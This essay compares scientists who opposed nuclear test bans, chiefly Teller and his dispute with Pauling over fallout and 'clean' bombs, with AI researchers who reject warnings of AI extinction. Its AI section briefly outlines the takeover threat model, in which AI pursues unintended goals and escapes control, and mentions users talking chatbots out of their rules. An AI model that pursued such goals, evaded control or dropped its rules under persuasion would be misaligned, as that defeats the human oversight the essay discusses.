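# Eminent scientists against limits: nuclear test bans and AI extinction risk

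## The two disputes and the role of scientists in them

On October 29, 1957, the physicist Isidor Rabi told President Dwight Eisenhower that it had been a great mistake to accept the views of Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, physicists who wanted the United States to keep testing nuclear weapons. Eisenhower replied that he thought both men were eminent in their field, and everyone present agreed, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957).

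Physicists argued in public over nuclear tests from the mid-1950s on, and AI researchers have argued since 2023 over whether advanced AI could kill all or nearly all people. In each dispute, some of the field's most distinguished people called for a limit or gave the warnings that would justify one. Equally distinguished colleagues worked against them, so officials and voters who could not judge the science had to choose between experts. The parallel is only partial, because Teller and Lawrence had built up the laboratories whose work a test ban would restrict, whereas in September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies asked for a slowdown of their own industry and President Donald Trump refused.

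### How a norm takes hold, and who resists it

Political scientists would call a limit of this kind a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity. A norm differs from a habit because it concerns what states, firms or people in a given role ought or ought not to do. People who break a norm meet disapproval and feel obliged to explain themselves, so a norm can exist before everyone obeys it. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is the United States, which kept land mines in South Korea in the 1990s but took pains to justify them because a norm against mines was emerging.

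They divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade governments that something people accept as normal is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, did this for wounded soldiers after he saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, and his campaign led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. Many norms never get past emergence. In the second stage, the cascade, governments adopt the norm largely because others have. They feel pressure to conform, they want legitimacy abroad, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalization, people take the norm so much for granted that they stop debating it, as few now debate whether women should vote.

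A norm reaches a tipping point between emergence and cascade, which Finnemore and Sikkink say rarely happens before about a third of the world's states have adopted it. Twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did in the next two decades. They call the one-third figure a tentative hypothesis and concede that nobody has a theory of why norms tip when they do. Which states adopt the norm also matters, because some are "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them.

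For nuclear tests and AI, which countries accept limits matters far more than how many do. In 1957 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested nuclear weapons, so a ban accepted by every other country would have stopped none of their tests. The most advanced AI is nearly as concentrated, in a few American and Chinese companies. Anyone campaigning for limits in either field therefore has to persuade a handful of governments, and sometimes a single president.

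Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that a new norm has to compete with older ones, but they say little about the people who defend the older norms. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, argues that this neglect distorted the whole field. Scholars picked cases in which a norm had spread, so they studied resistance mostly where it had failed and overlooked cases in which nothing changed. Bloomfield uses the term "norm antipreneur" for an actor who defends an entrenched status quo against challengers.

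Antipreneurs start with advantages. An entrepreneur has to show both that there is a problem and that the proposed norm would solve it, and an antipreneur can try to block the norm by disputing either claim. The simplest way to deny the problem is to call the warning alarmist. Bloomfield draws here on the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, who found that people tend to stay with what they have unless it fails catastrophically. If the problem becomes undeniable, the antipreneur can still attack the remedy, which is untried and puts at risk whatever people have invested in the existing order. Legro's work suggests that even a discredited arrangement usually survives unless a credible replacement is ready and has some support.

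Institutional rules can also be obstacles. Bloomfield's examples include the veto in the UN Security Council and the three-quarters vote that the International Whaling Commission needs to change a quota. In the United States, a treaty banning nuclear tests similarly needs the approval of two thirds of the senators voting. Opponents also use delay as a tactic. In a UN budget committee, they resisted modest funding for work on preventing mass atrocities, and the Secretary-General needed four years to secure it.

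Defenders of the status quo can still lose. Crises open what Bloomfield calls windows of opportunity, which either side can use. The two sides can also switch roles. Japan and Norway kept the same position on whaling, but they were defending the status quo until the moratorium of 1982 and have been challenging it since.

The theory fits the two disputes imperfectly. Bloomfield distinguishes entrepreneurs from antipreneurs most sharply where treaties or centuries of practice have entrenched the older norm. Countries had been testing nuclear weapons for only twelve years when Rabi spoke to Eisenhower, and companies have been building very large AI models for less time than that. For less settled fields, Bloomfield allows for Clifford Bob's model, in which two rival campaigns use much the same tactics against each other. The looser term "counter-entrepreneur" covers both situations. It means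 a person or group that works to stop a proposed norm from taking hold, however old the arrangement they are defending.

There are also positions in between. A "competitor entrepreneur" wants a new norm but disagrees about its content, and a "creative resister" concedes a small change to keep most of the status quo. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta are arguably creative resisters. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* that in September 2026 both men played down fears of runaway AI while stressing each company's responsibility for the safety of its own products.

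### Why a scientist's standing counts

Expertise can help a norm or block it. Finnemore and Sikkink cite a study of the cleanup of the Mediterranean, in which ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. They also cite studies of the World Bank, where economists resisted norms about relieving poverty because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

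In the disputes over nuclear testing and AI, outsiders depend on experts even to know whether a problem exists. People cannot taste radioactive strontium in milk, or inspect a machine that does not exist yet to see whether it would escape control. Anyone who wants to establish or deny the problem therefore needs the support of someone who understands it. Officials have a more respectable reason to wait when a co-inventor of the technology calls a warning alarmist than when a senator does.

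Even when scientists on both sides have equal standing, those who oppose the warning may have an advantage, because those who warn need officials to accept a chain of claims, while their opponents may only need officials to doubt one of them. This is an inference from the theory, and at least one major fact counts against it. The Senate approved a partial test ban in 1963 even though Teller testified against it.

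Eminence is also only a rough guide to how much a scientist knows about the particular question, though outsiders tend not to separate a scientist's reputation by field. Designing a hydrogen bomb does not make anyone an authority on genetic damage, and neither does a Nobel Prize in chemistry. Questions about extinction from AI likewise involve forecasting, economics and politics as well as machine learning, and a great computer scientist may have no special training in those other fields.

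### Nuclear tests, fallout and bans

A nuclear test is an explosion that weapon designers set off to learn whether a device works, how much energy it releases and what it does to its surroundings. The energy comes from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium and plutonium, or from fission combined with fusion, the joining of light atoms. A thermonuclear or hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to ignite fusion, and many designs get much of their energy from further fission.

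Fission leaves radioactive fragments. When a bomb goes off near the ground, the fireball sucks up soil or coral, the fragments stick to it, and the heavier particles come down as local fallout over hours or days, mostly downwind. A large explosion also lifts fine particles into the stratosphere, where they drift around the world for months or years before they settle. One of the fragments, strontium-90, resembles calcium chemically, so it passes from grass to cow's milk and into children's bones. A test in the Pacific could therefore expose a family in Ohio to fallout, though they had no say in the test.

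Most people first learned of this from the Bravo shot. On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a thermonuclear device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It yielded about 15 megatons, roughly two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Fallout fell on inhabited atolls and on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the announced danger zone. All 23 of its crew fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. A month after the shot, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

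Nuclear test bans can be partial or comprehensive. A partial ban forbids explosions in some environments, usually the atmosphere, the oceans and space, but allows them underground, where the earth normally traps most of the radioactivity. It reduces fallout but leaves weapon designers largely free to continue their work. A comprehensive ban forbids every nuclear explosion, which makes it hard for a country to gain confidence in a new design. To verify it, the parties must detect underground explosions from far away, which is much harder than detecting explosions in the open air.

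Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist, had co-invented the design of the American hydrogen bomb. Lawrence, who won a Nobel Prize for the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, directed the radiation laboratory at Berkeley and had founded the Livermore weapons laboratory with Teller. Their chief ally in government was Lewis Strauss, a financier who until 1958 chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which made and tested the bombs. In June 1957, while American delegates at a conference in London were pressing for a temporary suspension of hydrogen-bomb tests, Lawrence, Teller and their colleague Mark Mills met Eisenhower and Strauss at the White House. By October the meeting had caused considerable controversy, according to a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Teller did not relent once formal negotiations began. The *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (1958)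 records his conviction that the talks in Geneva would end in an agreement that seriously disadvantaged the United States.

On the other side, Linus Pauling, a Nobel-winning chemist, organized scientists' petitions against testing. Rabi, a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired Eisenhower's science advisory committee in 1957. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, became one of the best-informed advocates of a ban with inspection. The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, helped give them an opening. The Soviet Union launched it less than four weeks before Rabi's conversation with Eisenhower, and Rigden (2007), in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, dates a new period in relations between American scientists and their government from that launch.

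### The warning about AI

On May 30, 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. The signers wanted "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) shows how much the organizers relied on the signers' standing. It lists among them authors of the standard textbooks, winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest honor) and the two most cited computer scientists. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Meta's leaders did not, and the release does not mention researchers who disagreed.

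The two most cited were Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio, who built one of the field's leading research centers in Montreal. Bengio still appears to be as worried, judging by CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairman of AMI Labs, is not worried about extinction, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). The three men shared the 2018 Turing Award, so an official looking for the most decorated experts on neural networks would find them on both sides.

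Like LeCun, Michael I. Jordan, whose work at Berkeley joined statistics to machine learning, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, reject the extinction warnings. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor whose ImageNet picture collection helped start the boom in deep learning, has said that she respects the concern but finds present harms more urgent.

The 2023 statement called reducing AI extinction risk a "global priority" but, unlike a test ban, prohibited nothing specific. This made it easier to sign and left opponents without a definite remedy to attack. Later demands were more specific. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown to let safety research catch up,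 with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*). Trump and his allies called such fears overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*), although the people calling for a slowdown were asking for a limit on their own business.

### Timeline

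- March 1, 1954: The Bravo shot spreads fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.
- June 24, 1957: Lawrence, Teller and Mills meet Eisenhower.
- January 1958: Pauling gives the United Nations a petition against testing with the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists.
- October 31, 1958: Test-ban talks open in Geneva and a one-year US suspension of tests begins. Eisenhower later extends it over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, as Time reported.
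- September 1961: The Soviet Union resumes testing, and the United States follows.
- August 5, 1963: The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty.
- September 24, 1996: The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opens for signature. The US Senate rejects it three years later.
- May 30, 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes the statement on extinction risk.
- July 28, 2026: AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier", their request for tools to slow development.
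- September 12–13, 2026: Amodei calls for a slowdown, and Trump dismisses the idea the next day.
- September 29, 2026: Trump announces a voluntary accord with AI companies that includes internal and external reviews.
- October 12, 2026: LeCun argues against slowing AI development at an event in Seoul.

"Counter-entrepreneur" describes the role that Teller and LeCun have played toward a proposed norm, and does not judge whether either of them was right.

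## Fallout, the clean bomb and the claim that testing was safe

The objection to nuclear tests that most people could understand was that fallout harmed families who had nothing to do with the weapons, including children not yet born. Teller and his allies answered that the harm was very small and that cleaner bombs would soon remove most of it. By the summer of 1958, Teller was also proposing that governments limit the fallout and let testing continue. These answers are hard to reconcile, since anyone who thinks fallout is trivial has little reason to spend years developing bombs that produce less of it.

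### The risk to one person

In 1958, Teller and Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, argued in a *Life* magazine article and a short book, *Our Nuclear Future*, that the risk from fallout was small. Their best-known line, which Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*, was that worldwide fallout was as dangerous as being one ounce overweight.

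Teller and Latter based the ounce figure on a calculation of radiation doses, which physicists at the time measured in roentgens. A dose of 400 or 500 roentgens at once would kill about half the people who received it. Teller and Latter put the fallout dose to a young child's bones in the northern United States, where fallout was heaviest, at about 0.003 roentgens a year. Natural radiation gave the same bones about 0.15 roentgens a year, fifty times as much. Moving from sea level to Denver added 0.015 roentgens from cosmic rays, and living in a brick house instead of a wooden one could add 0.03.

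To estimate the harm from the dose, they used figures for lost life from Hardin Jones, a medical physicist at Berkeley. By those figures, one roentgen shortened a person's life by five to ten days, so a lifetime of fallout at the level of the time shortened it by one or two days. Being 10 percent overweight shortened it by a year and a half. For someone who should weigh 150 pounds, 10 percent is 240 ounces, so each extra ounce meant a little over two days lost.

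Teller and Latter acknowledged that fallout might be harmful. They calculated that, if harm is proportional to dose, each megaton of fission would give perhaps 200 people leukemia or bone cancer, and the tests up to then would cause about 10,000 cases. About 6,000,000 people would die of those diseases anyway over the next thirty years, so the additional cases would be statistically undetectable. They added that the true figure could be several times higher, or zero.

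Their comparison with natural radiation has held up. The UN radiation committee later estimated that the average person's dose from fallout peaked in 1963, after much heavier testing, at around 5 percent of the natural background.

The comparison with everyday risks is weaker, because smokers choose to smoke and X-ray patients get a diagnosis in return, while children who drank milk with strontium in it had not chosen the risk. Averages also hide the higher doses some people received. Teller and Latter mentioned sheep on poor Welsh hill pastures with about ten times the usual amount of strontium-90. Their figures for worldwide fallout also left out the Marshall Islanders who lived downwind of the Bravo shot. They put the islanders' dose at 175 roentgens and wrote that everyone was apparently in good health. Many of those who had been children on the islands later developed thyroid tumors.

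### Pauling's petition and the televised debate

Pauling wrote his appeal against testing on May 15, 1957, with help from scientists at Washington University in St. Louis. In *Science and Peace*, his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, Pauling (1963) recalled that more than 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks and that the total eventually reached 11,021 from 49 countries. Some accounts give a lower figure, which comes from the copy he gave the United Nations in January 1958. Oregon State University catalogues that copy as the work of Pauling and 9,234 others.

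The signers asked for an international agreement to stop testing at once. They said that any added radiation damages health and increases the number of children with serious defects in future generations. They also warned that continued testing would spread the bomb beyond the three countries that had it, and said that scientists had a special responsibility to make the dangers known. The length of the list showed how widely scientists shared the concern, but readers could learn little from it about how many signers had studied radiation.

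Strauss had used signatures in the same way. In October 1956 the White House released Strauss (1956), *Memorandum for the President*, a statement on testing and the fear of fallout, endorsed by what he called a "distinguished and representative group of American scientists".

Pauling and Teller debated on KQED, San Francisco's public television station, on February 20, 1958. According to *The Pauling-Teller Debate* in Issues in Science and Technology, Pauling read aloud from the *Life* article, including its line that the people should be "honestly and completely informed". He said that the article did not do this, and read out passages that he called untrue or seriously misleading. He said that if testing continued at the current rate, genetic mutations would harm 15,000 children a year.

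Teller replied that nobody had proved by "decent and clear statistics" that such small amounts of radioactivity caused cancer or leukemia. He said they might do damage, do none, or even help, and added that even the clothes men wore could cause mutations in sperm. But he spent most of his time on the Soviet Union and on Hungary, where he was born, and said he was even more fond of freedom than he was opposed to killing. Pauling kept trying to bring him back to the genetic damage.

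Issues in Science and Technology gives Teller the advantage throughout, largely because he was better on camera. Krepon thinks the argument from freedom won, though he considers Pauling right about the health effects. Both are judgments of the performance and aren't based on a poll of viewers. Krepon also quotes Sidney Hook, an anti-communist philosopher at New York University who took Teller's side and called the effects of fallout part of the "tragic costs of freedom". Hook's version of the argument is more candid. He accepts that tests may kill people but says the alternative is worse, so no finding about radiation could refute his argument.

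### One dose, very different totals

Much of the quarrel over numbers arose because a small risk to each person becomes many deaths when multiplied by the world's population. About 2.9 billion people were alive in 1958, so a one-in-a-million chance of death for each of them, which is too small for most people to think about, would mean 2,900 deaths. Teller and Latter's 10,000 cases come to about one chance in 290,000 for each person, which is why they could publish the figure in a book meant to reassure.

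Spreading the harm over time has a similar effect. Time's *The Atom* put Pauling at one extreme of the controversy and Teller at the other. Pauling estimated that a single 50-megaton bomb would lead to 40,000 babies born with defects in the next few generations, and another 400,000 defective or stillborn babies over 6,000 years. *Time* calculated that the larger figure came to slightly more than one a week. Pauling knew that he could state his own figures in two ways. According to Andris (1959), a student reporter at the University of Oregon, he told an audience there that testing was increasing mutant births by 1 percent, or 15,000 a year.

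Teller and Latter's own genetic estimate was not far from this. They assumed that 50 roentgens per generation would double the natural mutation rate and that the tests so far were adding about 0.05, an increase of 0.1 percent. They also thought that radiation levels could rise as much as fivefold if testing continued at the same rate, which would make the increase 0.5 percent, or half of Pauling's figure. In 1962 Teller was still using a fallout dose of 0.003 roentgens a year. In notes for Hans Bethe, *Comments on the article "The Fallout Scare"*, Pauling accepted that dose as compatible with his own work and still counted about 10,000 people harmed for every megaton exploded.

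The totals differ mainly because the two sides counted different things. Teller and Latter counted two diseases in people already alive. Pauling added inherited defects and the deaths of embryos and infants, and from the spring of 1958 he also added carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon produced when neutrons from a nuclear explosion hit nitrogen in the air. Plants take it up, and it ends up in every cell of every living person. It lasts about 8,000 years on average, so most of the people it would harm have not been born. The Soviet scientist O. I. Leipunsky pointed out in 1957 that carbon-14 could eventually do more genetic damage than all the other fallout. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, published a similar calculation in 1958 and put the eventual toll at about 10,000 people per megaton.

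| Estimate by | Tests included | Harm counted | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teller and Latter, 1958 | About 50 megatons of fission, to 1957 | Leukemia and bone cancer | 10,000, possibly zero |
| Atomic Energy Commission scientists, as Pauling (1959) reported | To late 1958 | Defects and early deaths from carbon-14, all generations | About 1 million |
| Pauling, 1959 | To late 1958 | The same | About 2 million |
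| Federal Radiation Council, 1962 | To the end of 1961 | Leukemia and bone cancer deaths, United States only | 0 to 100,000 |
| Pauling, 1963 | 600 megatons, to 1963 | Early deaths among people then living | About 2 million |
| Pauling, 1963 | 600 megatons, to 1963 | Gross defects in children, all generations | About 1.6 million |

The commission's own scientists and Pauling, its most famous critic, differed only by a factor of two in their estimates for carbon-14. That gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Pauling said in 1963 that the true numbers might be five times higher or lower, or even further off. He also expected about ten times as many embryonic, newborn and childhood deaths as gross defects. Only a small part of this harm would appear in the first generation, about 10,000 children with gross defects and 100,000 early deaths.

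The two men therefore disagreed partly on a moral question, whether a government may cause many deaths if each person's share of the risk is tiny. Pauling held that every additional child born to suffer mattered, however small a fraction of all births these children made up. President John Kennedy took the same view in July 1963, when he told Americans that "even one human life" lost should concern them all. Teller and Latter replied that a society that worried about every chemical as it worried about radiation would have to stop all change. They had a point, because no government rejects every policy that might cause a death. Medicine and transport also put small risks on many people, but those people mostly share in the benefits, whereas people in neutral countries hardly benefited from the tests.

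### Whether small doses do harm at all

All these totals depend on an assumption about doses too small to study directly. In 1958 the evidence on cancer came from people who had received large doses, such as survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, radiologists and patients treated with X-rays. Scientists had to guess the effects of smaller doses. One possibility, now called the linear no-threshold model, is that harm is proportional to dose all the way to zero, so a hundredth of the radiation causes a hundredth of the cancers. Another is that doses below some threshold do nothing, in which case the death toll from fallout could be zero. A third is that small doses help, because the body responds to a little damage by repairing itself better.

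Teller and Latter called proportionality plausible but unproven. They pointed out that Denver gets more natural radiation than cities at sea level but had a lower leukemia rate in 1947, with 6.4 cases per 100,000 people compared with 10.3 in San Francisco. This is weak evidence for a threshold, as they partly admitted, because the two cities differ in many other ways. It does support their more modest claim that any effect of fallout was too small to notice among the other causes of leukemia.

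They were much less doubtful about the effects on heredity. In their book, they wrote that any amount of radiation, however small, can with little doubt cause mutations. Headings in the popular press were bolder. In 1962, the *Saturday Evening Post* ran part of a series by Teller under a heading that said test fallout might be slightly harmful or slightly beneficial to humans. Pauling objected that this would mislead readers, since geneticists agreed that such radiation was harmful.

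Willard Libby, a chemist on the Atomic Energy Commission, went further than Teller. Krepon reports that Libby claimed fallout could increase 15,000 times without hazard. In 1956 Libby called the carbon-14 from bombs essentially safe. He later won a Nobel Prize for using carbon-14 to date ancient objects. Few people knew more about the physics of carbon-14, but its effect on human genes over thousands of years was a question for other specialists.

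Since then, evidence has strengthened Pauling's case on cancer and weakened it on heredity. In 2023, INWORKS researchers who had followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, even among workers whose lifetime dose stayed below roughly 10 roentgens. Most people got less than that from fallout, so the finding makes a threshold at fallout doses less likely but doesn't rule one out. Researchers have also followed tens of thousands of children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors and found no clear rise in birth defects or inherited disease. Because radiation causes inherited mutations in mice, advisory bodies still assume some risk to human descendants, though a smaller one than geneticists assumed in the 1950s.

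Most regulators still use the linear model, partly because it is cautious and simple. It still has critics, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider relying on it. Most likely, the tests killed people, probably at least many thousands, and nobody will ever be able to identify most of them. Teller was right that nobody could detect the deaths in the statistics of the time, but they could still have happened.

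### The promise of a clean bomb

A bomb without fallout would remove the fallout objection to testing, and a bomb that gets nearly all its energy from fusion makes far less strontium and caesium for its size. When the weapons laboratories called a bomb 96 percent clean, they meant that its fission yield, the part of its explosive force that comes from fission, was only 4 percent of the total.

On May 29, 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission (1957) announced that weapons with greatly reduced fallout would become part of the American stockpile. Less than four weeks later, Lawrence, Teller and Mark Mills made the case for such weapons to Eisenhower in a meeting of about 40 minutes. According to the transcript in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Demonstration Shot for Operation Hardtack* (1957), Eisenhower told reporters on July 3 that the scientists had said they could eventually make completely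 clean bombs and that the bombs were already 96 percent clean. A test ban would therefore stop them from developing a completely clean bomb.

Eisenhower liked the idea enough to suggest sharing the technology with the Soviet Union. Outside the Oval Office, Teller asked an aide to tell the president that this would be unwise, according to *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* of Brotherhood of the Bomb, a history of Lawrence, Teller and Robert Oppenheimer. On June 26 Eisenhower predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years, with no fallout to injure innocent bystanders.

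The best argument for clean bombs was that they would kill fewer civilians in a war. Teller and Latter accepted that fallout from a nuclear war, unlike fallout from tests, would endanger countless people. They argued that if the United States had to use nuclear weapons to stop an invasion, dirty ones would kill the civilians it was trying to defend. They thought it inexcusable to give up tests that might prevent those deaths. This argument was consistent with their view that fallout from tests was trivial, and it gave them a humane reason to continue testing.

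But "96 percent clean" gave people little idea of how much fallout a bomb would make. A 5-megaton bomb that was 96 percent clean would still get 4 percent of its yield, or 200 kilotons, from fission. It would make about 13 times as many fission fragments as the Hiroshima bomb, which yielded about 15 kilotons, all of it from fission. Eisenhower told reporters that the new bombs had only 4 percent of the radioactive fallout of "the original bomb". A listener who thought he meant Hiroshima would have underestimated the 5-megaton bomb's fallout by a factor of more than 300. At a *Pre-press conference briefing (1957)* two weeks later, Strauss had to explain that the percentage was relative to the yield. Aides also reminded Eisenhower of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's remark that no weapon that did a dirty job could be called clean.

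The percentage applied only to very large bombs. Eisenhower (1958) said in *The President's News Conference* of April 30 that hydrogen bombs were about 4 percent dirty, while the very small ones were largely 100 percent dirty. Armies might fire small battlefield weapons near friendly towns, so the cleanest designs helped least with the use that Teller and Latter stressed. Supporters could answer that this was a reason for more tests.

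The government also found it hard to prove its claims. Eisenhower promised to let foreign observers measure a clean explosion, and in October 1957 the commission considered how to do it. The most convincing method was to let the observers analyze the debris chemically, but this might reveal how the bomb worked. Firing instrumented rockets through the clouds of one clean and one ordinary explosion would cost about a million dollars and convince fewer people. The laboratories assumed in one message that the device would have to come close to "the magic number 96 percent". Alvin Graves and William Ogle, two senior test officials at Los Alamos, preferred a third option, which was to prolong the negotiations with the United Nations until the test series was over.

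In *The President's News Conference* of March 26, Eisenhower (1958) announced a plan to invite UN observers to a large low-fallout explosion in the Pacific that summer. The device weighed ten tons before the designers added any shielding, and the United States never fired it.

### Why clean bombs did not replace dirty ones

The first obstacle to the clean bomb was its weight. Herbert York, Livermore's director, calculated that it would weigh three to five times as much as a standard hydrogen bomb, and the versions planned for testing in 1958 were much too big for the missiles then on order. Brotherhood of the Bomb shows that Livermore was also working on dirtier bombs at about the same time. In 1956 York told the commission that the laboratory was close to a small, light hydrogen bomb that would double the yield for a given weight. That bomb got much of its energy from fission and would make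 far more fallout.

Even a bomb with no fission would release neutrons that make the surrounding soil and water radioactive. In *Memorandum From Bethe to Killian*, Bethe told James Killian, the president's science adviser, that an explosion on the ground would create at least 1 percent as much radioactivity in the soil as a pure fission bomb of the same size. He therefore saw no practical interest in making a weapon cleaner than that. Teller had recommended Harold Brown of Livermore as the person who knew most about clean weapons, and Bethe reported that Brown was very skeptical that anyone could build a completely clean one.

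Designers thought of surrounding the bomb with boron to absorb the neutrons. But a Livermore designer told the historian Gregg Herken that "you're back where you started from," because boron absorbs only slow neutrons, and the plastic that slows them would itself produce radioactive carbon.

Carbon-14 was the more serious problem for the health argument. Pauling pointed out that fusion bombs make more of it per megaton than ordinary ones. He estimated in 1963 that carbon-14 would cause about 1.5 million of the 1.6 million gross birth defects from all tests up to then, so most of the defects would still occur without the fission fragments. But fission fragments accounted for nearly half of the gross defects in the first generation, and they were also the source of the strontium in milk. Clean tests would therefore have done much more for people then alive than for distant descendants.

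The armed forces were not eager for clean weapons either. In February 1958 the White House aide Frederick Dearborn (1958), in *Memorandum to the President*, urged Eisenhower to build a stockpile of them in every size. He attached a paper by John Morse, a naval captain on the commission's staff, who wrote that the stockpile contained no clean weapons and that the military showed "little real interest" in them. Morse expected the objection that people exaggerated the hazards of radioactivity. He replied, "Perhaps, but no one knows," and concluded that common sense meant avoiding them where possible. Teller had treated the same uncertainty as a reason to keep testing. Morse also saw that promoting clean bombs implied that existing ones were dangerously radioactive, but thought the public already believed this.

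That April, Senator Clinton Anderson charged that the military was stockpiling dirtier bombs while diplomats talked about clean ones. Eisenhower said he knew of no officer who had asked for dirtier bombs, and that at least 40 percent of the coming tests had cleaner weapons as their main purpose. He conceded that nobody seemed to have reworked any existing bombs. Reference works list low-fission versions of a few very large aircraft bombs from around 1960, but the numbers built are not public, and such versions never became the standard American weapon. The laboratories did make progress toward lower fission, but the forecast that armed forces would give up explosive power or missile range to get it was wrong.

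### Rationing the fallout

By July 1958 Teller and Libby were worried that public opinion would force the government into a complete ban. American and Soviet experts were meeting in Geneva to discuss how to detect tests. Teller and Libby sent a teletype to John McCone, who had just succeeded Strauss as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and McCone handed it to an official on July 30.

In *A Limited Test Moratorium*, Libby and Teller (1958) offered two plans. The first would let the United States and the Soviet Union each release fallout from one megaton of fission a year beyond their test sites. The second would ban all fallout beyond the sites but still let any country test underground. They admitted that the second would be easier to police.

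The ration would have reduced fallout without ending it. Teller and Latter had estimated that past tests produced about 50 megatons of fission, of which about half fell near the sites. Most of that came after 1952, so distant fallout had averaged perhaps four megatons a year. A ration of one megaton for each of the two countries would have cut that roughly in half. Their book also estimated about 400 cases of leukemia or bone cancer for each megaton that escaped, or about 800 cases a year if both countries used their full ration. The plan also favored clean designs, since a bomb that was 96 percent clean could yield 25 megatons before it used up a country's ration, even if all its fission products left the site.

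Libby and Teller were open about the purpose of both plans, which was to allow the work needed for battlefield weapons, clean bombs and lighter missile warheads. The ration would also allow some explosions to help develop defenses against missiles. They warned that without such an offer the country might have to stop testing altogether, and they believed that others could hide small tests. In Bloomfield's terms they were creative resisters, willing to reduce fallout so that testing could continue. Teller had been moving in this direction for some months. The headline on Champion (1958), *Debate with Pauling*, a newspaper story about the television debate, reports him as saying that underground hydrogen-bomb tests were safe.

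The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 looks much like the second plan. It too allowed underground tests, unless radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders, but it was stricter in forbidding every explosion in the atmosphere, however clean. Teller still opposed it, probably in part because the Senate could reject it and leave the atmosphere open for tests, whereas in 1958 he was offering a limited ban to head off a complete one.

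Although Pauling wanted all tests to end, he called it a tragedy that governments had not banned atmospheric tests sooner. They had blamed their failure to agree between 1959 and 1961 on disputes over inspecting underground tests, which the 1963 treaty did not cover. By his count, 450 of the 600 megatons exploded up to 1963 went off in 1961 and 1962.

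## The scientific case against AI extinction risk

Pauling and Teller disagreed bitterly about fallout, but both could start from the same measured doses of radiation. AI researchers have no comparable measurements, because nobody has built the machine they are arguing about. The extinction warning rests instead on a chain of predictions: companies will build AI far more capable than people, it will pursue goals its makers did not intend, nobody will be able to stop it, and the result will be extinction rather than a lesser disaster. The best-known skeptics dispute different predictions in this chain. They also disagree with one another, and one of them, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, wants the public to boycott the industry's main product.

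### LeCun's case for safer designs

LeCun argues that today's AI is too limited to be dangerous, and that more capable AI will need a new design, which engineers can make safe. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly by predicting the next piece of a text. LeCun thinks this teaches them too little about the physical world and leaves them poor at planning. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that outside mathematics and software, current AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

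In lectures in 2023 he also gave a mathematical reason for doubting these models. If a model has a small chance *e* of making an error at each word and can never recover, the chance that an answer of *n* words is correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, a 1,000-word answer is correct 37 percent of the time, and a 10,000-word answer is almost never correct.

The weak point is the assumption that the model cannot recover from an error. Newer models check and correct their work, and they can now write long mathematical proofs, which a single wrong step would ruin. *Two dire warnings* (Marcus, 2026) discusses one such proof by OpenAI, about the equations of fluid flow. LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is also large, because an AI would need those skills to break into computers or help design its successor.

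LeCun described his alternative in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The machine would use a "world model" to predict the result of each of several possible plans. It would then score the results against objectives its designers had fixed and carry out the best plan. Some objectives would be guardrails, such as a rule against swinging a knife when people are nearby. Users can sometimes talk a chatbot out of its rules, but this machine would reject any plan that broke a guardrail. LeCun adds that people seek power because evolution gave them that drive, and that engineers have no reason to build it into a machine.

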